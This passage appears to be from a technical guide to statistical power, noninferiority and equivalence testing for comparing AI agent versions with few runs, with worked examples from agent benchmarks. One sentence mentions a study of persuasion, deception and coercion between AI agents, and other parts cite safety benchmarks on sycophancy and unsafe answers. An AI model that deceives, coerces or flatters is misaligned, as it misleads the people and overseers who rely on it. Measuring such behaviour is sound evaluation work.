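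These figures assume that the old version's true failure rate is zero, which twenty runs without a failure don't establish. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of completing twenty runs without a failure. If the old version fails once, the new version must fail at least seven times for a significant result with Fisher's test, and if the old version fails twice, at least nine times. If the old version's true failure rate is 5% rather than zero, the power to detect a true rate of 30% in the new version drops from 76% to 45%, although the gap between the two rates narrows only from 30 points to 25.

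When both versions can fail, the developer adds up the probabilities of all the significant tables among the 441 possible ones. With a two-sided Boschloo's test and an old version that succeeds half the time, the results are:

| True success rate, new version | Power |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 75% | 34% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 85% | 66% |
| 90% | 82% |

With twenty runs per arm and a baseline of 50%, the test can therefore reliably detect only improvements of about 40 percentage points or more. It detects a 10-point improvement in 8% of experiments, barely above the 5% false positive rate it allows.

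### Differences in scores

For scores, the difference that a test can detect depends on how much the runs vary. If both arms follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, the smallest difference Δ that n runs per arm will detect with 80% power is approximately

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/n).

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With twenty runs per arm, Δ is 0.89 standard deviations, or 0.91 for a t-test, which uses an estimate of σ. For a one-sided test, 1.645 replaces 1.96 and Δ falls to about 0.8 standard deviations. When the gap is 0.9 standard deviations, a run of the better version beats a run of the other about 74% of the time.

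Many real differences between agents are too small to detect with twenty runs per arm, and halving a difference quadruples the number of runs needed. In the experiments by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, replacing a model with a larger one from the same family raised scores by 0.9 standard deviations, a difference that takes about 21 runs per arm to detect. The widest gaps between two agents on the same model were 0.6 standard deviations for one model and 0.4 for another, which would take about 39 and 113 runs per arm.

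Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that they picked these gaps after seeing the data, which makes the gaps look easier to detect. They advise planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. The developer also needs an estimate of σ, and a small pilot may not provide a good one. Jarmak's monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats a recommendation from reinforcement learning to use at least twenty pilot runs, which is as many as one arm of the planned experiment.

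### What a one-sided test saves

A one-sided test needs about 21% fewer observations than a two-sided test at the same level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts and a new version that halves the rate. To detect the improvement with 80% power, a two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per arm and a one-sided test needs 3,679. For scores, a one-sided test with about 16 runs per arm has the same power as a two-sided test with twenty.

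A one-sided test loses its advantage over a two-sided test if it uses a 2.5% level. With success counts, it may have no advantage even at 5%, as with Fisher's test when one arm never fails. Boschloo's test keeps some of the advantage in that case, requiring four failures in the other arm instead of five. Small differences remain undetectable with twenty runs per arm, because a one-sided test only lowers the threshold for scores from 0.9 standard deviations to 0.8.

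### Ten runs per condition in Skill Roulette

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) plans a large set of such comparisons. It studies agent skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. A coding agent sees a skill's name and description and decides whether to open the file. The study will measure how often agents open a relevant skill and whether the skill's wording, the number of other skills or the phrasing of the task changes that rate. It is a registered report, a plan published before data collection, so it has no findings yet.

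The plan has 20,400 runs across eight combinations of harness and model, at an estimated cost of about $1,900. Most conditions get ten runs for each kind of task and combination, and the unmodified baseline gets 60. Lee and colleagues calculated the power of a two-sided Boschloo's test to detect a 25-point difference:

| Runs compared | Rate in the reference condition | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 18.2% |
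| 20 and 20 | 50% | 34.1% |
| 10 and 60 | 95% | 53.2% |
| 40 and 60 | 95% | 91.4% |

With a reference rate of 50%, 80% power would take 60 runs in each arm. With ten runs in each arm, two conditions can differ significantly only if their observed rates are at least 40 points apart.

Lee and colleagues chose to test many ideas with low power rather than test a few with more power. To limit false positives, they count an idea as supported for a given agent and kind of task only if several comparisons are significant. For the phrasing of the task, for example, at least two of five must be. This keeps the chance of false support below 5%, but power remains low. If all five phrasings changed the rate by 25 points and the comparisons were independent, they would find support only about 23% of the time. This figure is approximate because the comparisons share reference runs. We should therefore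 expect many negative results even if the ideas are right, and Lee and colleagues warn in their plan that a non-significant result does not establish the absence of an effect.

Reusing the 60 baseline runs for many comparisons reduces the number of runs needed, but anything a provider changes after those runs will affect every comparison with the baseline in the same way. Lee and colleagues will shuffle the conditions within each part of the study, but this won't prevent the problem because they will collect the baseline first.

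### Nine benchmark passes are 4,500 runs

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 benchmark passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each pass is one run on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the totals are about 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent. Twenty runs per agent are therefore too few to detect gains of 1 or 2 points.

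The score of a pass varies much less than that of a single run because it is an average over 500 results, so most of the luck in individual runs cancels out. Between passes by the same agent, scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5/2)², or about 9, passes per arm. A single run scores either 0 or 100, so its standard deviation is 50 points if the agent succeeds half the time. With 50 in place of 1.5, the same formula gives about 9,800 runs per arm.

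Nine passes require only about half as many runs because each agent repeats the same 500 tasks, which removes the variation between easy and hard tasks. The conclusion then applies only to those 500 tasks.

The formula also treats the standard deviation as known, so some of the smallest sample sizes it gives are too small for an exact test. At the median spread, it gives two passes per agent for a 5-point improvement and one for a 10-point improvement. With only two scores per agent, no permutation test can reach the 5% level, so the developer would need to analyse the results task by task.

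### Power calculated from the result

After a non-significant result, a team may calculate the power of its test by assuming that the true success rates equal the observed ones. For the earlier result of 9 and 15 successes out of 20, those rates are 45% and 75%, which give the 38% power calculated above. The team might then argue that the improvement is real but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

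This "observed power" adds nothing to the p-value. A small observed difference gives a high p-value and low observed power, and a large one does the opposite. With a normal approximation, each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power:

| Two-sided p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |

Exact tests follow this pattern less closely because their p-values change in steps. Any clearly non-significant result still has an observed power below about 50%, whether or not there is a real difference. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) documented the many publications that recommended calculating observed power to interpret non-significant results, and argued that this practice is fundamentally flawed.

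The mistake persists in medicine. *Misplaced Confidence in Observed Power* (2019) criticises a team for claiming 89.7% power based on the effect in its own trial data. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) describes a related habit of using the observed effect to calculate how many more subjects would have made the result significant. This calculation always gives a larger sample size, even when the treatment has no effect.

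A power calculation is still useful after the experiment if the assumed difference comes from somewhere other than the experiment's results. For example, if a team decided beforehand that a 20-point gain would justify the new version, it could report the experiment's power to detect a gain of that size.

### Why significant results overstate the effect

Suppose the true success rates are 50% and 60%, and the developer uses a two-sided Boschloo's test with twenty runs per arm. The test finds a significant difference in 8% of experiments. A significant result requires a difference of at least five successes, or 25 points, and six or seven successes if the observed success rates are near 50%. Every significant result therefore overstates the true 10-point gap. Significant gaps average about 39 points, almost four times the true gap, and about 4% of significant results favour the worse version.

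Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these problems type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. They recommend estimating these errors before and after collecting data, using a realistic effect size from outside the study. One of their examples, recounted in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), is a study with 6% power. Significant results from such a study would overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

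Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help neither to design a study nor to interpret its results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect worth having instead. *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), a post on Daniel Lakens's blog, points out that Gelman himself has since said he wouldn't use the method in practice and values it mainly as rhetoric. Because the dispute is over what researchers should calculate, it doesn't change the arithmetic for 50% and 60%. Developers should still expect a significant gain from twenty runs per arm to shrink when they repeat the experiment.

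The exaggeration is most harmful when developers use the first result to choose the size of the next experiment. A developer who observes a 39-point gain would conclude that about twenty runs per arm are enough to confirm it. If the true gain is 10 points, the developer needs nearly 400 runs per arm for 80% power. A repeat with twenty would probably not show a significant difference, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the improvement had disappeared.

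### More power from the same number of runs

#### Pairing

The gain from pairing depends on the correlation r between paired scores. If the scores in each arm have the same variance σ², the average difference over n tasks has variance 2σ²(1 − r)/n. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty pairs are as precise as forty unpaired runs per arm. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) calculates that 268 shared questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.037 between two models on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. With twenty questions, the detectable difference would be about 0.14.

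Pairing can also reduce power when each run's outcome is success or failure. Suppose the true success rates are 50% and 80%, with twenty runs per arm.

| Design | Power, two-sided |
|---|---|
| Separate arms, Boschloo's test | 49% |
| Pairs, new version never fails a task the old one solves | 58% |
| Pairs, results within a pair unrelated | 37% |

The last row shows the expected result if all the pairs are repeats of one task in stable conditions. Pairing also fails if the two versions do not get the same task. Jarmak had to abandon a planned paired analysis because one arm transformed the code repository before the agent saw it, while the other used the original.

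#### Graded scores

Recording only whether a run passed discards how far its score was from the pass mark. Suppose scores are normally distributed, the new version raises them by 0.91 standard deviations, and the pass mark is the old version's average. The success rate then rises from 50% to 82%. With twenty runs per arm, a t-test on the scores has 80% power, while a test on the pass or fail results has about 55%.

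A score may measure something other than the success the team cares about. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing those 10 runs reduced the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107, which would cut the number of runs needed by about a third. A developer should write the rule for such exclusions before seeing which version benefits. If a language model assigns the scores, the more powerful test may also detect the kind of judge bias that Arawjo simulated.

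#### Tasks of middling difficulty

If the old version solves a task 98% of the time, the new version can improve on it by at most 2 points. A success rate near 50% has room to move in both directions, and changes often have larger effects there. For example, if a new version triples the odds of success, a rate of 50% rises to 75%, but a rate of 95% rises only to 98%.

However, results also vary most when the success rate is 50%. Twenty runs per arm give 34% power to detect a rise from 50% to 75%, and 58.5% power to detect a fall from 100% to 75%. Tasks with a success rate near 50% are therefore better for finding improvements, but a developer worried about losses should include tasks that the old version almost always solves.

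Selecting tasks by their past results carries another risk. If an agent solved a task in five of ten runs, its true rate may be well above or below 50%, and the rate in new runs will tend to be closer to the true one. If we compared the new version with the old results, we would mistake this shift for an effect of the change. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem in the part of *Skill Roulette* on task phrasing by picking the skill description with a rate closest to 50% and then collecting new reference runs for it.

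#### Pooling

Combining several small comparisons can give much more power than any one of them has alone. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studies persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, using 216 comparisons of particular models in particular settings. After correction for 216 tests, a single comparison at the smaller sample size could not reach 80% power for any effect below 40 points. Pooling 18 pairs of models lowered the detectable effect in each setting to 10 points or less, and pooling across settings as well lowered it to 2 or 3 points.

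A pooled result measures the average, so a gain on one task can hide a loss on another. *Skill Roulette* pools two actions in one comparison to get twenty runs per arm. Because opposite changes could cancel out, Lee and colleagues will report each action separately.

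## Why finding no difference does not show equality

With twenty runs per arm, a test is likely to detect only very large differences, so most comparisons will find no significant difference. Teams often report such a result as "no loss of performance", especially when they want to adopt a new version that is cheaper or faster, but a test for a difference cannot support that claim.

### What a null result leaves open

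The reasoning behind a difference test goes as follows:

1. The test assumes that the two versions are equal.
2. If the p-value is low, equal versions would rarely produce a result this extreme, which is evidence that they differ.
3. If the p-value is high, equal versions would often produce a result this extreme. Unequal versions might often produce one too.

To conclude that the versions are equal, the developer must also assume that the test would probably have detected any difference large enough to matter. With small samples, this assumption is usually false. If a change lowers an agent's true success rate from 75% to 50%, a two-sided Boschloo test on twenty runs per version misses the drop in 66% of experiments.

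Even a tie is weak evidence of equality. Suppose each version succeeds in 12 of its 20 runs. The probability of that result is 3.2% if both true success rates are 60%, and 1.4% if the old version's rate is 70% and the new one's is 50%. The tie is therefore only a little over twice as probable under equality as under a 20-point loss.

A team could also get a null result by doing very few runs. With three runs per arm, a two-sided Fisher's test can never reach significance at the 5% level, even if the old version always succeeds and the new one always fails. If a null result showed equality, this test would show that any two agents are equal.

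### Starting from an unacceptable difference

Noninferiority and equivalence tests avoid this problem by making the null hypothesis that the difference is unacceptable. The developer may claim otherwise only if the data contradict that hypothesis. Let d be the new version's true success rate minus the old one's, and let m be the margin.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the test rejects it |
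|---|---|---|
| Difference (two-sided) | d = 0 | d ≠ 0 |
| Noninferiority | d ≤ −m | d > −m |
| Equivalence | d ≤ −m or d ≥ m | −m < d < m |

A noninferiority test with a margin of 10 points starts by assuming that the new version scores at least 10 points below the old one. A small sample can rarely rule out a loss that large, so having too few runs now makes it harder for a team to justify adopting the new version.

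The standard equivalence test is called TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". For a 5% level, the developer:

1. tests the null hypothesis that d ≤ −m, at a one-sided level of 5%;
2. tests the null hypothesis that d ≥ m, also at a one-sided level of 5%;
3. claims equivalence only if both tests reject.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing. If the new version is worse by the margin or more, a false claim of equivalence requires wrongly rejecting d ≤ −m, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to reject as well cannot make a false claim more likely.

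#### Why the interval is 90%

The developer can reach the same conclusion with a 90% confidence interval, which contains every value of d that neither of two one-sided 5% tests would reject. Both TOST tests therefore reject exactly when the whole interval lies between −m and m.

A 90% interval gives a 5% test for equivalence. The interval misses the true difference in 10% of experiments, 5% on each side, and a false claim of equivalence requires a miss on one particular side. If the true difference is a loss of 10 points and the margin is also 10, the developer wrongly claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies above the true value.

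For the tie at 12 successes each, an approximate 90% interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 24. The developer could therefore claim equivalence only with a margin above 24 points.

Medical trials commonly test noninferiority at a one-sided level of 2.5%, which corresponds to the lower end of a 95% interval. For tests of whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original, regulators accept 5% on each side, which corresponds to a 90% interval. For the tie at 12 successes, using 2.5% instead of 5% raises the smallest margin the data could support from 24 points to 28. A developer testing agents can defend either level by choosing it in advance and reporting it, but 2.5% has the advantage that the same 95% interval also gives the usual two-sided 5% test for a difference.

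### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Each of these statements describes a different position of the interval:

- "We detected no difference" means that the interval includes zero.
- "We did not establish noninferiority" means that the interval includes losses as large as the margin.
- "The new version is worse" requires the whole interval to lie below zero.

With an interval from −28 to +28 points, the first two statements are true for any ordinary margin. The interval shows neither that the new version is worse nor that the versions are equal.

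All three situations occur in one evaluation in *Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They built a controller that takes over small decisions for a biomedical agent, such as which files are relevant and when to stop. When a small local model made these decisions, they report no measurable change in the agent's score on five of six benchmarks. However, they did not establish noninferiority on any of the five benchmarks where they could judge it. On one of those, seqqa2, the score fell by 1.3 points (95% interval −2.8 to −0.1), so the controller did make the agent worse on that benchmark.

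Hou and colleagues also ran a control that records each decision point but leaves the agent's requests to its model unchanged. Apart from small delays, this is the same agent. It still failed the noninferiority test on four of five benchmarks, so failing this test does not show that an agent is worse.

The table below gives the verdict for each position of a 95% interval, with a margin of 10 points.

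| 95% interval for d, in points | Difference detected? | Noninferior? | Equivalent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12 to +35 | Yes | Yes | No | Better by more than the margin |
| +3 to +25 | Yes | Yes | No | Better, by an uncertain amount |
| −4 to +25 | No | Yes | No | Noninferior, and possibly much better |
| −6 to +6 | No | Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| −8 to −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worse, but by less than the margin |
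| −28 to +28 | No | No | No | Unresolved |
| −25 to −3 | Yes | No | No | Worse, perhaps by more than the margin |
| −35 to −12 | Yes | No | No | Worse by more than the margin |

#### A detected loss within the margin

A version can be both worse and equivalent, as in the row from −8 to −2. Gringras (2026) found a real case in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested whether scaffolds change models' scores on safety benchmarks. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, producing 60,112 graded answers. The scaffolds were ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools; multi-agent, in which a critic reviews the answer; and map-reduce, which splits each question into parts for separate calls to the model. Before collecting the data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in either direction.

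Averaged over all models and benchmarks, ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, with a 90% interval for the change from −1.19 to −0.30. The interval excludes zero and lies within the margin, so the loss was statistically significant but too small to matter by the registered standard. The evidence for any loss was fairly weak. When Gringras left out one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated loss fell to 0.5 points and was no longer significant.

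Each scaffold was also compared with direct answers on each benchmark separately. Only four of these 12 comparisons showed equivalence, but the other eight had little in common:

| Position of the 90% interval | Comparisons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within −2 to +2 | 4 | ReAct on social bias: −0.72 to +0.31 |
| Entirely below −2 | 4 | Map-reduce on truthfulness: −20.54 to −18.14 |
| Entirely above +2 | 2 | Multi-agent on truthfulness: +3.20 to +5.12 |
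| Above zero, on both sides of +2 | 1 | Multi-agent on sycophancy: +0.85 to +3.31 |
| On both sides of zero and of +2 | 1 | Map-reduce on sycophancy: −1.54 to +2.07 |

The sycophancy benchmark measures whether a model resists agreeing with the user's opinion. Three of the eight scored significantly better than direct answers. The comparison in the last row leaves equivalence unresolved, because its interval extends 0.07 points beyond the margin. It does establish noninferiority at the 5% level, because the interval's lower end is above −2. Eight of the 12 comparisons establish noninferiority by that standard, and four establish equivalence.

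Two methods can be equivalent on average and still differ on individual models or benchmarks. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.24 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. ReAct was equivalent to direct answers overall, but it scored 5.2 points lower on the benchmark that tests whether models refuse the right requests.

#### Pass, fail and inconclusive

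Software tests normally pass or fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for testing agents after a change. To check one agent against a required success rate, it calculates a 95% Wilson interval. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it; otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

This rule has the same logic as a noninferiority test, because an agent passes only when the data rule out an unacceptable success rate. If the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. Twenty runs are too few to pass at this threshold, because even if all twenty succeed, the lower end of the interval is 83.9%.

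For a comparison of two versions, Bhardwaj uses a different rule, based on δ, the smallest loss that matters:

- The new version fails if a one-sided difference test is significant and the observed loss is at least δ.
- It passes if the difference test is not significant and the power to detect a loss of δ is high enough.
- In all other cases the verdict is inconclusive.

The power requirement makes this much better than accepting every null result, but a pass still does not rule out a loss of δ. Suppose δ is 10 points, the old version's true success rate is 90%, and each version has 155 runs, which gives 80% power. If the old version succeeds 140 times and the new one 131 times, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.06, so the new version passes. But the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 0.4.

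In this design, a version with a true loss of 10 points passes in about 20% of experiments. A noninferiority test with a 10-point margin would pass it in at most 5%. The version fails under this design only about half the time, because the observed loss is less than 10 points in the other half. Bhardwaj's theorem gives a failure rate of at least 80%, but the proof uses only the significance of the difference test and omits the condition on the observed loss.

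### Choosing the margin

The margin should be based on how much harm a drop in the success rate would do. Suppose a team runs an agent 1,000 times a month, a new version saves $1.20 a run, and each extra failure costs $30 of staff time. The new version saves $1,200 a month, but a drop of 4 percentage points would cause 40 extra failures and cancel that saving. The margin must therefore be below 4 points, and if the team wants to keep at least half of the saving, it should be 2 points.

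The same loss in percentage points can be much more harmful at one success rate than at another. A 2-point loss raises the failure rate from 30% to 32% for an agent with a 70% success rate, but doubles it from 2% to 4% for an agent with a 98% success rate. For this reason, Gringras reports equivalence separately for each benchmark, and explains the 2-point margin as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

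When medical researchers compare a new drug with a standard one, the margin also has to be smaller than the standard drug's advantage over a placebo. Otherwise a drug with no effect could count as noninferior. Trials often use a margin that preserves at least half of that advantage. The same check works for agents. If an agent solves 60% of tasks and the bare model solves 50%, a new version that is no better than the bare model could count as noninferior under a 10-point margin. A 5-point margin would preserve half of the agent's advantage.

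#### Why the margin must come first

Any interval fits inside some margin, so a developer who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always claim equivalence. The 12 intervals in Gringras show how much depends on the choice:

| Margin | Comparisons that show equivalence |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 of 12 |
| 2 points | 4 of 12 |
| 3 points | 5 of 12 |
| 5 points | 6 of 12 |

A team that planned only a difference test and found no difference cannot then pick a margin and claim equivalence or noninferiority. But if a planned noninferiority test succeeds and its confidence interval also lies entirely above zero, the team may claim an improvement without correcting for a second test.

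Developers often claim that a compressed model is equivalent to its original without stating a margin in advance. Compressing a model means storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims and found that none had stated a margin in advance. Singh does not call any of the claims false, because the audit covered only the evidence the developers reported.

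#### A fixed margin and the cost of precision

Singh uses a fixed margin of 2 points and calculates how many questions a benchmark would need. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share q of the questions, the number needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · q / m².

On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, the typical value of q was 14%. At that value, a margin of 3 points needs 962 questions, a margin of 2 points needs 2,164, and a margin of 1 point needs 8,656. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions. A noisier comparison, with a higher q, also needs more questions, but it doesn't change how large a loss is acceptable.

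These numbers are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. The formula gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, but equivalence requires both to succeed. If the models are truly equal, both succeed in only about 60% of experiments. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives 80% power overall and raises the requirement on MMLU to about 3,000 questions. The original formula is correct for noninferiority, which involves only one test. Both calculations assume no true difference. If the new version is slightly worse, the developer needs even more questions.

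#### A margin built from noise

Hou and colleagues instead set the margin from the variation between benchmark passes by the original agent:

m = 2.8σ/√R,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between passes and R is the number of passes. The constant 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the formula for the smallest detectable difference. A natural objection is that a noisier baseline gives a wider margin and so makes the test easier to pass.

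The results for the control that leaves the agent's requests unchanged support this objection. On SeqQA, a benchmark about DNA and protein sequences, the interval for the control's score extended to a loss of 0.5 points. The control failed because two baseline passes had agreed closely, which gave a margin of only 0.23 points. On seqqa2, the interval extended further, to a loss of 0.9 points, but the control passed because the margin was about 1.1 points.

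A simplified calculation shows the effect more generally. Suppose the baseline has five passes and the new version has one, and that the interval reflects only the variation between passes. Consider a new version whose true score is 1 point lower:

| Standard deviation between passes | Chance of passing, noise-based margin | Chance of passing, fixed 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
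| 2 points | 10% | 7% |

With a fixed margin, noise makes it harder to establish noninferiority, as it should. With the noise-based margin, more noise makes the worse version more likely to be accepted. The rule would also accept a version identical to the baseline only 21% of the time, at any noise level. Extra baseline passes lower that rate further, because they shrink the margin towards zero. The actual rates for Hou and colleagues will differ, because they calculate their intervals by resampling tasks. They also report a wider margin that allows for the new version's variation, but they do not use it for any verdict.

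The developer should base the margin on the harm a loss would cause, and use the noise to decide how many runs to do. A loss smaller than the usual variation between passes might go unnoticed, which is one argument for basing the margin on noise, but small losses add up. A 1-point loss causes 100 extra failures in 10,000 runs, however much the score varies from one pass to the next.

### Can the experiment reveal a loss?

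A noninferiority test can also succeed because the experiment could not distinguish a bad agent from a good one. If every agent fails all the tasks, or the tasks are so easy that every agent solves them, a broken new version will match the old one perfectly.

Small samples make this problem worse, because intervals are narrower when success rates are near 0% or 100%. If both versions fail all 20 of their runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is −16 to +16 points. If each succeeds in 12 of 20, it is −28 to +28. With a margin of 20 points, the developer could claim noninferiority on impossible tasks but not on tasks of medium difficulty.

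Including such tasks also dilutes a loss. In Nguyen's experiment, all the differences between arms came from 83 of the 231 coding tasks, so a 5-point margin on all 231 would allow a loss of almost 14 points on those 83. Similarly, if a server problem ruins 30% of the runs in both arms, a true loss of 10 points shrinks to 7. Careless work like this makes it harder to establish a difference but easier to establish noninferiority.

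In medical research, assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. It is different from an agent's detection sensitivity, and extra runs cannot provide it if a loss in performance doesn't show up on the chosen tasks or in the grader's scores. Some drug trials check assay sensitivity by including a placebo group when that is ethical. If the standard drug does not beat the placebo in the trial, a finding that the new drug is noninferior to the standard one means little.

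A developer can add a third arm that is known to be worse, for example by using a weaker model, removing a tool that the tasks require or cutting the number of steps. The plan should say that a noninferiority verdict counts only if the experiment also shows that the weakened arm is worse than the old version. With twenty runs per arm, the experiment can reliably detect this only if the weakened arm is about 40 points worse. The check therefore shows that the tasks can reveal a very large loss, but a loss of 10 points might still go undetected.

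Map-reduce happened to serve this purpose in Gringras's study. It lost 8.3 points on the bias benchmark and 19.4 on the truthfulness benchmark. Both benchmarks could therefore reveal a loss, which makes the finding that ReAct was equivalent on them more convincing. No scaffold did significantly worse on the sycophancy benchmark, although large changes for individual models show that its scores can change.

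The developer needs to check the grader in a similar way. Hou and colleagues gave their language-model judges a strong answer, a deliberately weakened one and an empty one for each of three tasks per benchmark. On one data-analysis benchmark, the judge gave the strong answers 93 to 100 points, the weakened ones 44 to 59 and the empty ones 0. The check also exposed a bug in how their software handled empty answers. This kind of check shows that the judge can recognise poor work, but the developer still needs tasks on which a worse agent would produce poor work.

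### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the new version is acceptable, which a noninferiority test does not. It requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes about the success rates before seeing the data. Bhardwaj offers this option in AgentAssay, using beta distributions. If the prior for a success rate is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the agent succeeds in *k* of *n* runs, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The prior acts much like adding *a* successes and *b* failures to the data. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all success rates as equally probable.

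The developer updates the distribution for each version and calculates the probability that the new version's loss is smaller than the margin. In Bhardwaj's version, the agent passes if the probability of a larger loss is below a chosen limit, and fails if that probability is very high. For the tie at 12 successes out of 20 and a margin of 10 points, the answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior for the old version | Prior for the new version | Probability that the loss is below 10 points |
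|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | 75% |
| Beta(60, 40) | Flat | 79% |
| Beta(60, 40) | Beta(60, 40) | 94% |

With a limit of 10%, the new version passes only in the last row. The prior in that row is equivalent to about 100 runs of the new version at the old version's success rate, five times as many as the developer has. It therefore assumes most of what the comparison was meant to establish. The middle row's prior is easier to defend if the team has 100 comparable runs of the old version, though stored runs may come from different conditions. With 2,000 runs per arm and the same success rates, all three priors would give a probability above 99%.

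With flat priors, the probability of equivalence, meaning a true difference within 10 points in either direction, is only about 50%. With so few runs, a developer who uses this method should report the result for flat priors alongside the result for any other priors, and should choose both the priors and the margin before seeing the data.

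## Running a noninferiority test on twenty runs per arm

To turn a permutation test into a noninferiority test, the developer adds the margin to every score in the new arm, then tests whether the shifted scores are higher than the old arm's scores. If the new version is worse by exactly the margin, the shift cancels the loss and makes the labels exchangeable again. If the loss is smaller, the shifted scores tend to be higher than the old arm's.

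Suppose the old version scores 71, 74, 78 and 83 in four runs, the new one scores 70, 75, 77 and 80, and the margin is 10 points.

1. Add 10 to the new scores, which become 80, 85, 87 and 90.
2. Rank all eight scores. The new version has ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 25.
3. Count the relabellings with a rank sum of 25 or more. There are two among the 70, the real labels and the one with ranks 5 to 8.
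4. Divide by the total to get a one-sided p-value of 2/70, or 0.029.

At the 5% level, the developer can claim that the new version is less than 10 points worse. A test on averages gives the same p-value here. To test for equivalence, the developer also subtracts 10 from the new version's original scores and tests whether the results are lower than the old version's scores. They are all lower, which gives a p-value of 1/70, so the scores establish equivalence.

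### The Hodges–Lehmann interval

The developer can find every margin that would pass without repeating the test. Subtracting each old score from each new one gives 16 differences:

−13, −8, −8, −6, −4, −3, −3, −1, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 9

With four runs per arm, the rank test passes at the 5% level if the shifted new runs lose at most one of the 16 pairings. The margin must therefore be larger than the second-biggest loss, which is 8 points. The same reasoning puts the upper end of the interval at the second-biggest gain, 6 points. The interval from −8 to +6 has a confidence level of 94%, because each end has an error rate of 2/70. The median of the differences, −1, is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the shift, and statisticians often call the interval the Hodges–Lehmann interval.

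Twenty runs per arm give 400 pairwise differences between the arms. The 90% interval runs from the 139th smallest difference to the 139th largest, and the 95% interval from the 128th smallest to the 128th largest. Each position is one more than the corresponding critical value of U given earlier (138 for the 90% interval and 127 for the 95% interval).

The confidence interval is usually wide. If the scores follow normal distributions and the two versions are equally good, a t-test with twenty runs per arm has 80% power to establish noninferiority only if the margin is at least 0.79 standard deviations. For equivalence, the margin must be at least 0.93 standard deviations. The rank test needs a slightly larger margin.

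With fewer runs, a test may have almost no chance of establishing equivalence. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two training runs each. The outcome was AUROC, here the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher score than a familiar one. The averages differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. In simulations based on the observed variation, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. More test images would reduce the noise within each training run but not the variation between runs.

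Knopov and Shvai also found that planning with an upper confidence bound on a pilot's variance, instead of the estimate itself, made undersized experiments much rarer. Their tests use Welch's method, which keeps the false-positive rate only approximately at the intended level.

A developer who never set a margin can still report the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each result would support. It calls this an exclusion bound, because a margin taken from the data cannot establish equivalence. One replication with a sample of 33 excluded only differences of 0.43 standard deviations or more, and the paper treats it as inconclusive.

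### When a shift is the wrong model

The shifted test is exact only if the new version's scores have the same distribution as the old version's, moved up or down by a constant. A test for any difference does not need this assumption if the runs are randomised, but we cannot know from randomisation alone how scores would be distributed if the new version were 10 points worse.

Scores with a maximum often break the assumption of a constant shift. If scores cannot exceed 100, shifting the old version's scores down by 10 points leaves none above 90. A single score of 100 from the new version would contradict that null hypothesis, even though the new version could score 100 in most runs and still be 10 points worse on average.

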